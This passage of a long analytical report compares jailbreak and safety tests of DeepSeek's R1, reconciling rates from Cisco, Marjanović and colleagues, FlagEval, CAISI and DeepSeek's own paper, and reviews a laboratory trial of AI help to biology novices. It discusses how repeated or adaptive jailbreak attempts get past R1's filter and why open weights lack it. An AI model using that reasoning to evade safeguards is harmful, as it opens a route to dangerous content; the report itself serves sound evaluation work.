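These results support the first testers' claim that R1 had weak safeguards on chemical and biological subjects, but not Amodei's stronger claim that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing bioweapons information. Llama Guard passed 15 of R1's 28 answers in this category and 70% overall, and a model with no safeguards would probably have done worse. However, Anthropic asked different questions, and an answer that passes isn't always a refusal.

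The study also doesn't show whether R1 was less safe than ChatGPT or Claude, because Marjanović and colleagues tested neither. They did find that small models already published by two American companies gave far fewer harmful answers about chemistry and biology than R1 did. Anyone can download those models too, so open weights don't explain R1's result.

### What Llama Guard could judge

Llama Guard classifies text as harmful or not, but it does not test whether a method in the text would work. Marjanović and colleagues do not describe having people check its classifications, so the share that were wrong is unknown.

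As in Cisco's test, the category mixes weapons with illegal drugs, so some of R1's 13 harmful answers may have been about drugs or ordinary poisons. The paper's example for the category concerns a highly toxic pesticide. According to the paper, a model should refuse such a request outright and leave out all chemical details, even if it presents them as educational. This seems to be a criticism of R1's answer, which suggests that R1 neither refused outright nor gave a full recipe.

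HarmBench has 200 stand-alone requests outside the copyright category, the same number the team used. If the team used those requests, many of the answers were probably easy to find on Google, and the 46.4% is weak evidence about uplift.

R1's visible reasoning may also have affected the score. The team wanted to examine both the reasoning and the answers, but their description doesn't make clear whether Llama Guard graded the two together. If it did, it could have flagged responses in which R1 discussed a dangerous subject at length and then declined, while V3 would have had no comparable text to flag.

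### Did learning to reason weaken the refusals?

The comparison with V3 is the best evidence so far on Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's training methods had compromised R1's safeguards. Unlike the models Cisco compared, R1 and V3 come from one company and were both built from V3-base, a model trained to predict text but not yet to behave like a chatbot. Any gap between the two therefore probably comes from what DeepSeek did after training V3-base.

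DeepSeek built R1 from V3-base rather than the finished V3, so R1's weaker refusals did not come from teaching a reasonably safe chatbot to reason. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek first trained a preliminary reasoning model and used it to produce about 600,000 worked examples. It added 200,000 examples of other kinds, then trained V3-base afresh on all 800,000. A last round of reinforcement learning included safety training.

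DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 separately from the same raw model, so R1 never had V3's refusals to lose. The results show that R1's training taught it to refuse chemical and biological requests much less reliably than V3's training did.

Reasoning training might be the cause, since a model rewarded for solving problems could become more inclined to solve whatever problem it receives. But DeepSeek may simply have included fewer refusals among R1's 800,000 examples, or put less effort into the safety part of the final stage. Marjanović and colleagues lean towards this second kind of explanation when they call the result unsurprising for a model without "extensive safety training". They say only that the comparison with V3 raises questions about reasoning training, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

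The results by subject also fit poorly with the idea that learning to reason weakened refusals of every kind. If it had, R1 should have been clearly worse than V3 on cybercrime and misinformation, where there were more requests, but it gave only three more harmful answers in each. Perhaps chemistry questions look more like the technical problems that R1 learned to solve, though many questions about hacking do too.

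### Jailbreaks made the models look alike

Marjanović and colleagues also asked R1 to write jailbreaks for HarmBench requests, then tried the jailbreaks on all four models. They again used Llama Guard to grade the responses.

| Model | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers with R1's jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 76.0% |
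| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 73.0% |

Gemma gave one harmful answer to 200 direct requests, but about 146 in 200 with jailbreaks. R1 had by far the highest rate of harmful answers to direct requests, but with jailbreaks its rate was slightly below those of Gemma and Llama. Each jailbreak rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the order of those three models could be due to chance.

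These results are good support for Cisco's basic finding that R1 was easy to jailbreak, and they also support the sceptics' reply that most other models were too. R1 did much worse than other models on direct requests, but not under these jailbreaks. The paper doesn't break the jailbreak rates down by subject, so there is no figure for weapons and drugs to compare with the 46.4%.

The direct-request result may be consistent with Schechner's report that DeepSeek's app refused plain requests about weapons of mass destruction. HarmBench's category covers much more than such weapons, and the app may have had a filter that was not part of the academic test.

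Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI found that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) also removed nearly all refusals from three closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their experiment used the 70-billion-parameter distillation of R1, which DeepSeek had built from Meta's Llama.

The test used StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests in six categories that comes with a language model to grade the replies. The grader records whether a model refused and, if it answered, scores how specific and convincing the answer is, which is more informative than a label of safe or unsafe. Before any further training, the distilled R1 and the three closed models refused almost every request. The full R1 did far worse on HarmBench, but the results don't conflict because they involve different models, requests and graders.

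Murphy and colleagues also tried about a dozen jailbreaks without further training, this time including the full R1. They concluded that R1 seemed "somewhat less robust" than the other models, though the gaps varied widely between jailbreaks. R1 stood out most on non-violent crimes, such as fraud, vandalism and hacking. Cisco's results also suggested that R1 was less robust than other models, but Murphy and colleagues' result gives no particular reason to worry about R1 and weapons.

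*aiXamine* (2026), a much later comparison, puts R1 level with GPT-4o. It scores models on three kinds of jailbreak, with higher scores for safer models.

| Model | Adaptive attack | Average over three kinds of jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 41.0 | 70.5 |
| R1 | 11.1 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 51.4 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 0.0 | 47.4 |

The adaptive attack, which revises its wording as it goes, is the closest of the three to Cisco's program. *aiXamine* confirms the gap that Cisco found between R1 and Claude, but not the smaller and more doubtful one between R1 and GPT-4o. The scores cover harmful requests in general. (R1's adaptive score may also rest on fewer requests than the others. Theirs are all whole numbers, as they would be with 100 requests, while 11.1 fits 11 out of 99 or even one out of nine.)

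In the same comparison, four Chinese open-weights models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family had average scores between 98 and 100. These results weaken any claim that Chinese or open-weights models can't resist jailbreaks.

### A Chinese retest with new prompts

HarmBench had been public for almost a year when DeepSeek released R1, so developers could have trained their models on its requests, deliberately or by accident. The FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, working with a laboratory at Peking University, tried to avoid this problem by collecting or writing new test material. The team published *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) in September and revised it after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

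It cautiously concludes that open-weights reasoning models "may tend to show more vulnerability" to harmful prompts and jailbreaks than closed ones. This supports the early warnings, and it comes from Chinese institutions, which had no obvious reason to embarrass DeepSeek. But the finding covers a group of models that included several from Alibaba and others from Microsoft and OpenAI, so it isn't specific to DeepSeek.

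The R1 model in the study was R1-0528, the May revision, so the results can't show directly how the January model behaved. The team used official services for most models, but DeepSeek replaced its older models with V3.1 partway through the study, so the team used other hosts for some of the work. As a result, DeepSeek's own filters may have screened some answers and not others.

The method otherwise improves on the January tests. The team ran each problem four times, because a reasoning model can respond differently to the same question. One run can't distinguish a model that always refuses from one that refuses three times out of four. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to analyse the responses, with separate questions about the answer and the reasoning. These included whether the answer had enough detail to help with a harmful activity, and whether the reasoning contained harmful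 material even though the answer was safe.

That second question matters for R1 in particular because DeepSeek shows users the model's reasoning, so a refusal does not keep dangerous details from them if the reasoning already contains those details.

The team reviewed a sample of GPT-4.1-mini's judgments by hand and found very few "clear and obvious" errors. They also warned against drawing large conclusions from a study of this size and noted that many of its error bars are wide. *FlagEval Findings Report* suggests that the early results were not an artifact of HarmBench's wording.

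### The American government's figures

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models (the original R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's announcement of 30 September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94% of "overtly malicious requests" under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

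The announcement does not include the rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, separate results for biology or chemistry, the number of requests, or the grader. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) mentions phishing and malware among the subjects, so the 94% may reflect requests about computer crime more than requests about weapons.

NIST called R1-0528 the most secure of DeepSeek's models, which suggests that the original R1 did no better. NIST's result is therefore consistent with the 100% attack success rate that Cisco reported for R1, and it strongly supports the claim that people could easily jailbreak R1. It doesn't test Cisco's comparison of R1 with American models, because NIST used newer American models than Cisco did. GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 86% in Cisco's test, so an 8% rate for GPT-5 and its contemporaries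 could mean that American developers had improved a great deal since then, while DeepSeek had not.

According to Ticong, CAISI ran the models on its own machines rather than through the developers' services. This is possible only for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, whose weights are public, so filters on the developers' services may again explain part of the gap with GPT-5 and Opus 4.

Gpt-oss is a useful comparison because, like R1, it is an open-weights reasoning model. If the 8% is an average over all four American models, gpt-oss can't have responded to more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. Ticong gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models, which would lower that limit to 12%. Her figures need some caution, though, because she also gives 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models, which doesn't match the official 94%. Either way, a developer can apparently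 release an open-weights reasoning model that resists a common jailbreak much better than R1-0528 did.

CAISI had no product to sell, but its announcement was openly political. It quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the report showed that "American AI dominates". The evaluation was more modest and included a warning, quoted by the government technology site MeriTalk, that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". Ordinary measurement error can't explain a gap between 94% and 8%, though the choice of jailbreak could have made it larger or smaller.

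### Scoring biology on its own

By 2026, the agency was scoring biology separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examines a later open-weights model from another Chinese company, using a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered these less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. The first testers of R1 claimed to have found the same kind of gap, and this assessment measured it with questions specifically about biology. The missing figure for R1 can't be inferred from these results, because the Chinese models of 2026 had different training.

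CAISI used language models to judge whether each answer fully complied, then counted how many of the expected keywords the answer contained. The keyword count roughly indicates how detailed an answer is, though the agency says the test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy".

Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, an effect that showed in the detail scores but would not have shown in a success rate. Murphy and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in February 2025, when two of their strongest jailbreaks sometimes made answers less harmful in ways that StrongREJECT did not fully catch. In one case, the jailbreak had turned a request into something much milder, and the grader still gave the answer a high score. Some of the successes behind R1's 72.5% and R1-0528's 94% may likewise be answers that contain less than the same model would have given to a plain request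 it was willing to answer.

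## DeepSeek's own safety report on R1

Months after Cisco reported a 100% success rate in jailbreaking R1, DeepSeek's researchers published their own jailbreak figures. R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbroken questions without its filter and 4.3% with it.

The first version of DeepSeek's paper on R1, from January 2025, had no safety report. It described a stage of training that rewarded harmless answers, and said R1 did worse than V3 on a quiz of Chinese facts because this training had taught it to refuse some of the questions. It did not report how often R1 answered requests it should have refused.

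The safety report appears in a later revision of the R1 paper and, with the same figures, in the supplement to Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version that Nature published in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the Nature article the first peer-reviewed study of the model. Peer reviewers don't normally repeat a paper's tests, and Nature printed the supplement unedited.

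### Six public benchmarks

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with V3, three American models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on six public safety tests. They took the scores for four tests from a Stanford leaderboard and ran the other two, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench, themselves. On every test except HarmBench, R1 scored between 94.8% and 97.5%, close to the competing models. Those five tests cover subjects such as social bias, insults, fraud and self-harm.

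On HarmBench, the bare model scored 35.0%, by far the lowest result in the comparison. Each HarmBench score corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 300, so the table also gives the number of unsafe responses it implies.

| Model | HarmBench safety score | Unsafe responses out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.0% | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 83.0% | 51 |
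| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 72.7% | 82 |
| V3, no filter | 67.0% | 99 |
| R1, no filter, reasoning hidden | 58.0% | 126 |
| R1, no filter | 35.0% | 195 |
| R1 with filter | 89.3% | 32 |
| R1 with filter, reasoning hidden | 96.3% | 11 |

Guo and colleagues attributed R1's low score to copyright. They wrote that the model "performs poorly on questions related to intellectual property rights" and gave the example of R1 failing to refuse a request for song lyrics.

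Copyright can't be the whole explanation, because HarmBench has only 100 copyright requests. Even if R1 failed all of them, 95 of its 195 unsafe responses would have been about something else. The 300 requests were probably the 200 stand-alone ones and the 100 on copyright. If so, R1 gave unsafe responses to at least 47.5% of the requests about crime, weapons and other harms, more than the 30% that Marjanović and colleagues found for direct requests.

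The copyright explanation works better for R1's final answers alone. When Guo and colleagues hid the reasoning that R1 writes before it answers, the number of unsafe responses fell by 69 to 126, and copyright could account for all but 26 of those. The drop suggests that R1 often wrote something unsafe in its reasoning and then gave an acceptable answer. DeepSeek shows users the reasoning, so the lower safety score, which includes the reasoning, is the relevant one for them.

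The report gives no separate HarmBench score for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and R1's average over the six tests is a poor guide to that subject. R1's reported average without the filter is 85.9%, compared with 92.2% for GPT-4o, which makes its HarmBench shortfall look modest. That figure differs from the average with the filter only in its HarmBench score, so it doesn't show how the filter affects the other five tests.

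### An in-house test with no weapons category

Guo and colleagues also wrote their own test. It covers 28 topics in four groups: discrimination, illegal and criminal behaviour, harmful behaviour, and moral and ethical issues. They wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each topic and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across the two languages.

None of the 28 topics is dedicated to biological or chemical weapons. The nearest are threats to national security, violence, drugs, and a catch-all for other crimes. Some questions on these topics may concern weapons, but each topic has only 20 different questions, and DeepSeek published results only for the four groups of topics. DeepSeek did address the subject in its filter's rules, which prohibit help with making "controlled biochemicals". But its safety report has no figure to compare with Enkrypt AI's 13% for CBRN content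 or Anthropic's statements about bioweapons.

The question group closest to biological and chemical weapons is illegal and criminal behaviour, with 11 topics and 440 questions. GPT-4o, as grader, judged 28.9% of R1's answers in this group unsafe when R1 ran without the filter, the highest rate of any model tested. The rates for the others were 22.5% for GPT-4o itself, 17.3% for V3, 14.5% for Qwen2.5, 14.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.3% for o1. The filter reduced R1's rate to 6.6%.

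Guo and colleagues wrote that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour. That fairly describes DeepSeek's service in this test, but the bare model came last.

Across all 1,120 questions, 25.2% of bare R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 22.0% of GPT-4o's. A gap that small could be due to chance, so on direct requests the two models were roughly equal. R1's results in other languages were similar. Guo and colleagues translated the test into 50 languages, and the bare R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%. (The scoring gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. A model that refused every question would have scored 80% and beaten both.)

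R1 refused only 5.6% of the 1,120 questions. Counting every other reply as a failure would have given it a failure rate of 94.4%. The grader's rate was much lower because most replies discussed the subject while pointing out the risks. That is often the right response, especially since the test includes questions on marriage and academic ethics.

### Jailbreaks against the bare model

For the jailbreak test, Guo and colleagues collected 2,232 jailbreak templates, combined them at random with questions from the in-house test, and compared the results with those for the original questions. The table shows the share of responses that were unsafe or were refusals; the rest were safe answers.

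| Model | Unsafe, original questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, original questions | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
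| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |

Jailbreaks raised the bare R1's unsafe rate by 60.7 percentage points, while no other model's rate rose by more than 18.8 points. It was also the only model without DeepSeek's filter that refused less often when jailbroken. Guo and colleagues wrote that refusals rose significantly for "all tested models", which is incorrect for the bare R1.

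These rates appear to be per attempt, whereas Cisco counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. If each attempt independently has an 85.9% chance of success, an attacker who tries twice will succeed about 98% of the time. DeepSeek's figure is therefore consistent with Cisco's 100%.

Some of the increase may come from stricter grading. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o revised grading instructions for the jailbreak test, with more emphasis on spotting manipulation, but the figures for the original questions come from the earlier test. Stricter grading can't explain much of R1's increase, though, because the same change applied to every model and GPT-4o's rate rose by only 8.4 points.

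The comparison with V3 is more informative than the one with American models, because R1 and V3 share a base model and neither had the filter in this test. V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbroken questions, less than half R1's rate. Marjanović and colleagues had found a much smaller gap between the two with jailbreaks that R1 wrote, so the size of the gap depends on which jailbreaks the tester uses.

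Guo and colleagues did not explain why R1 did so much worse than V3. They wrote that the two reasoning models in the test, R1 and o1, "rely more heavily on the risk control system" than the others. They could measure this for R1 but could only test o1 together with any filters OpenAI had added. Their claim about reasoning models therefore rests on R1 alone, and o1 may have resisted the jailbreaks mostly because of its training.

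### What the filter changed

The filter removed about 95% of R1's unsafe answers to jailbroken questions, but only about 66% of its unsafe answers to the same questions asked directly. As a result, the filtered service gave unsafe answers less often to jailbroken questions (4.3%) than to direct ones (8.5%).

Guo and colleagues did not explain this odd result. A likely reason is that a jailbreak adds suspicious text to a question, which makes it easier for the filter to catch than a plain question. The filter's first written rule also requires V3, which reviews the flagged conversations, to look for attempts to manipulate the model.

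The filter also blocked harmless answers. On the 1,120 original questions, it cut unsafe responses from 282 to 95 but raised refusals from 63 to 306. If R1 wrote much the same answers both times, at least 56 of the answers the filter blocked, or nearly a quarter, would have been graded safe. Even with the filter, R1 refused fewer questions than o1.

At an unsafe rate of 4.3% per attempt, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. The test also used ready-made templates not adapted to DeepSeek's filter. An attack that revises its attempts after each failure, as Cisco's program did, might succeed more often against the filtered service than the templates did.

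Guo and colleagues counted a blocked answer as a refusal, but they did not say whether the service holds answers back until the filter has reviewed them. If it does not, a user may have time to read or copy an answer before the filter blocks it.

These limits help reconcile DeepSeek's figures with the answers that KELA and The Wall Street Journal apparently got from DeepSeek's own service. A tester who kept trying could get past a filter that lets a few per cent of answers through.

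### Who gets the filter

The filter does not come with R1's weights, so people who use the model through another company lack this protection unless that company builds its own filter. Guo and colleagues made building one easier by publishing the full instructions that V3 receives. They did not publish the keyword list, but a company could write one, and V3 is also free to download. This helps businesses that want a safe product, but the 85.9% figure still applies to anyone who runs R1 privately to get help with a weapon.

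According to Guo and colleagues, open-source models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen have worse jailbreak problems than closed ones because local copies lack a risk control system. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) repeated the point and named both R1 and Qwen2.5 as vulnerable.

DeepSeek's own results support this only in part. Under jailbreaks, Qwen2.5 had an unsafe rate of 29.7%, close to GPT-4o's 30.4% and Claude's 26.2%, though its result may include the effect of a filter. V3 had no filter in the main comparison and still did far better than R1. The lack of a filter doesn't explain why R1 produces so many more unsafe answers than V3, though it does explain why nothing catches them when R1 runs on a private computer.

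### "Moderate" and "superior"

Guo and colleagues concluded that R1's safety without the filter is "generally at a moderate level", comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and that the filter raises it to a "superior standard".

The comparison with GPT-4o is reasonable for direct requests, where the in-house test found little difference, but badly misleading for jailbreaks. R1 gave unsafe answers to six out of seven jailbroken questions, nearly three times GPT-4o's rate. A reader who saw only the conclusion would not expect so high a rate from a model of "moderate" safety.

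"Superior" fits the filtered results better. Under jailbreaks, the filtered R1 had a lower unsafe rate than any of the other companies' models, and on the original questions its rate was about the same as o1's. But DeepSeek designed the filter, wrote the questions and assembled the jailbreak templates. Its researchers may have had the same kinds of harmful request in mind when they made the filter and the test, in which case the results would overstate how well the filter handles requests they had not thought of. An outside test of the filtered service would be better evidence.

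DeepSeek's researchers agree with the outside testers that R1 without its filter is easy to jailbreak. Their figures are stronger evidence for this than most of the early reports, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's failures. They disagree with the testers about how much this matters, because they treat the filter as part of the product. That is a good defence of DeepSeek's app, but a weak one of the decision to publish the weights, which anyone can run without the filter.

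In the ethics statement of their paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that jailbreaks can lead R1 to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its improved reasoning gives such plans "better operational feasibility and executability". Most of the early testers had shown only that R1 would answer harmful requests, not how usable its answers were.

DeepSeek presented no test of this, and its example was explosives, not a biological or chemical weapon. The grader judged whether an answer was unsafe, not whether its plan would work. The closest evidence DeepSeek gave comes from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in ordinary academic subjects. R1 got 89.8% of the chemistry questions right, compared with 80.1% for V3, and 90.7% of the biology questions, compared with 88.1%. A model that is better at chemistry could well produce better dangerous plans, but exam questions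 are very different from weapons work. In Anthropic's tests on pandemic pathogens, R1 scored only about 17 out of 100.

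## Why the results differ and how they were repeated

Published success rates for R1 range from 4% to 100%. The table compares the main tests, including several of the later R1-0528. The last column shows which of the four questions each test covered: whether the model answered (1), whether the answer was on the harmful subject (2), whether it was correct and usable (3), and whether it helped more than a search engine would (4).

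| Tester | Model or service | Requests | What counted as harm; grader | Biological and chemical prompts | Result | What the tester published | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | DeepSeek's chat service | Jailbreak | Instructions for toxins; grader not named | Not stated | Toxin instructions | A brief description, without the text | 2 |
| Unit 42 | A distilled model | Jailbreak | Restricted information; grader not named | None on weapons | Answers on every subject tried | Screenshots, no rates | 2 |
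| Cisco | R1, access not stated | Jailbreak, one success enough | An "affirmative answer"; software and some human checks | Perhaps 7 of 50, drugs included | 100% | Rates overall and by category | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Enkrypt AI | Probably the full R1 | Probably direct | "Graduate level" chemistry, biology or cybersecurity content; grader not named | Not stated | 13% | One rate, three ratios, one answer | 2 |
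| Anthropic | R1, later R1-0528 | Probably direct | Failure to refuse; grader not named | 24 for R1-0528 | R1 answered "most"; R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 | Remarks, then refusal counts | 1 |
| The Wall Street Journal | Probably DeepSeek's app | Both | Harmful text; reporters and unnamed experts | One or two known | Bioweapon plan and bird flu instructions | Descriptions of the answers | 2 |
| Marjanović and colleagues | R1 | Both | Text flagged as harmful; Llama Guard | 28, drugs included | 46.4% direct; 72.5% for jailbreaks on all subjects | Rates, by category for direct requests | 2 |
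| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | Both | Specific and convincing harmful answers; a language model | Probably 20, drugs included | 30.0% direct, 39.6% jailbroken | Rates by category | 2, partly 3 |
| CAISI | R1-0528 on its own machines | Jailbreak | Responding to a malicious request; grader not named in the announcement | Not stated | 94% | An overall rate | 1 |
| DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 with and without its filter | Both | Answers below its safety standards; GPT-4o | No weapons topic | 25.2% direct and 85.9% jailbroken; 8.5% and 4.3% with the filter | Rates by group of topics | 2 |

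KELA and the Journal get a 2 on the strength of their own descriptions, since outsiders can't read the answers.

None of these testers appears to have published an expert's judgement of whether R1's answers about biological or chemical weapons were correct and usable. Anthropic came closest, but its experts rated the questions rather than the answers. Its score for R1's knowledge of pathogens came from separate tests, so it doesn't show whether the answers that alarmed Amodei were right.

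### One model, four rates

Enkrypt AI's 13%, DeepSeek's 25% and 86%, and Cisco's 100% can all come from the same model, R1, because the testers made different requests, put in different amounts of effort and used different standards for success.

The two lowest rates both seem to come from direct requests, so the gap between them probably comes from differences in the questions and the grading. Enkrypt AI asked about advanced science and hacking, while DeepSeek's questions ranged from drug dealing to marriage. The subject of the questions can change a rate considerably. In *FlagEval Findings Report*, R1-0528's rate on undisguised harmful prompts was 30.0% overall, but ranged from 0% to 75% across six categories of 20 prompts each.

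Language may matter too. Half of DeepSeek's questions were in Chinese, and *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found a considerable difference in safety between Chinese and English. DeepSeek's researchers saw less of a problem in their 50-language test, where the bare R1 scored at least 60 out of 100 in every language.

The effect of effort is clearest in DeepSeek's own figures, where jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate on the same questions from 25.2% to 85.9%. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* likewise calls the company's models robust against direct harmful requests but "brittle" under jailbreaks. "Robust" seems too strong for R1, since Marjanović and colleagues got harmful answers to nearly half of their direct requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

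Getting from 86% to 100% takes only a little persistence. Suppose that each attempt has an 85.9% chance of success, independently of the others. One attempt at each of Cisco's 50 requests would leave about seven that had not worked. With three attempts at each, the chance that all 50 work at least once is

$$(1-0.141^3)^{50}\approx 0.87$$

Cisco used other requests and another attack, so this is only an illustration. But a few attempts per request could well have been enough.

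What a test counts as a failure can affect the result as much as a jailbreak does. In the tests reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, the bare model had a 25% failure rate on direct questions. Counting every reply except a refusal as a failure would have raised that rate to 94%, an increase of 69 percentage points, compared with the 61 points that the jailbreaks added.

Counting every response except a refusal as a successful attack would also make a perfect score easier to reach. The bare R1 refused 1.9% of the jailbroken questions, so under this rule a tester would have about a 38% chance of scoring 50 out of 50 with one attempt per question. Cisco staff checked at least some of the jailbreaks, so the company's standard for success was probably stricter.

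Averaging these rates, or picking one as R1's true rate, would therefore be a mistake. The 46.4% from Marjanović and colleagues is the most relevant published figure for someone who simply asks the model about chemical or biological weapons or drugs, though it is based on 28 requests. A rate close to 100% is more realistic for someone who runs a private copy and keeps trying jailbreaks.

### Answers with little in them

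A test that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack overstates the attacker's success when replies are vague or off topic. StrongREJECT, the 2024 test that Murphy and colleagues used, solves part of this problem because its grader scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

Suppose a model replies to ten harmful requests, two in detail and eight with empty generalities. A program that looks for refusals will report a 100% success rate, while a grader like StrongREJECT's will report one nearer 20%.

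Two tests of R1-0528 also gave very different rates, though the gap was smaller than in this example. CAISI reported that the model responded to 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The FlagEval team used StrongREJECT's scoring on 96 jailbroken prompts and got 39.6%. The two tests also used different jailbreaks and requests, so the gap can't all be attributed to scoring.

The choice of jailbreak can change which model looks safer. *FlagEval Findings Report* gives the March 2025 version of V3 a jailbreak score of 66.7%, much worse than R1-0528's. DeepSeek's researchers had found that the earlier version of R1 did far worse than the earlier version of V3. DeepSeek may have improved R1 in the May update, or the two sets of jailbreaks may have worked better on different models.

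The FlagEval team's grader also judged 31.9% of R1-0528's answers detailed enough to help with a harmful activity. In another 6.7% of cases, the answer was safe but the reasoning contained risky material. These figures partly answer the third question, since they separate detailed answers from vague ones. But the grader was a language model that could not check whether a method worked, so a confident, specific answer would still count as detailed enough to help even if its method was wrong.

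### A trial in a real laboratory

Even a correct answer may not help much, and to find out, researchers have to watch people try to use it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

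The participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no instruction in the science. Their five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a gene-delivery virus in place of a dangerous one. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

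The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group that had them, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they took about six days less. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could range from a modest hindrance to a considerable help.

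In the recorded conversations, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing, which may explain why the effect was so small. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do the work by hand.

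These participants had access to models such as Claude Sonnet 4, which far outscored R1 on Anthropic's pathogen tests. The company filters were also off, making the set-up more like a private copy of R1. If those models gave novices only modest help, R1 would probably have given them no more. This is an inference from test scores, because Hong and colleagues did not include any DeepSeek model.

The most serious of the trial's limits is that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its main result can't rule out a substantial benefit.

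The tasks also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately rather than as one project. The trial tested only novices, so it can't show what a trained biologist would gain, and it did not cover chemical weapons.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and nothing released after August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that a high score on a written test can overstate the help a novice gets in a laboratory, but it is weak evidence about how much today's models would help.

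### How the findings changed in repetition

The early results soon reached people who had not read the original reports, and several results changed as they were repeated. Most of the changes made R1 look worse or its American competitors look better.

In its press release, Enkrypt AI wrongly described a test of chemistry, biology and cybersecurity as a test of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. Tech Monitor and IT-Online, a South African news site, repeated that description.

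The firm's most quoted number changed more. Enkrypt AI wrote that R1 was "11x more likely to create harmful output than Open AI's o1". That ratio came from a separate test from the CBRN one, covering hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and crime. It was also the largest of three ratios, the others being 6 for Claude 3 Opus and 2.5 for GPT-4o. Since R1 produced harmful content in 45% of the attacks, GPT-4o must have done so in about 18% and o1 in about 4%.

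TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*, turned a comparison with o1 into one with chatbots in general, although Enkrypt AI's figure for GPT-4o was less than a quarter as large. "Dangerous" is also a much stronger claim than "likely to create harmful output". BGR, another technology site, told readers that they didn't even need to attempt a jailbreak. That may be true of the CBRN test, but Enkrypt AI had disguised its requests in the test that produced the 11-times figure.

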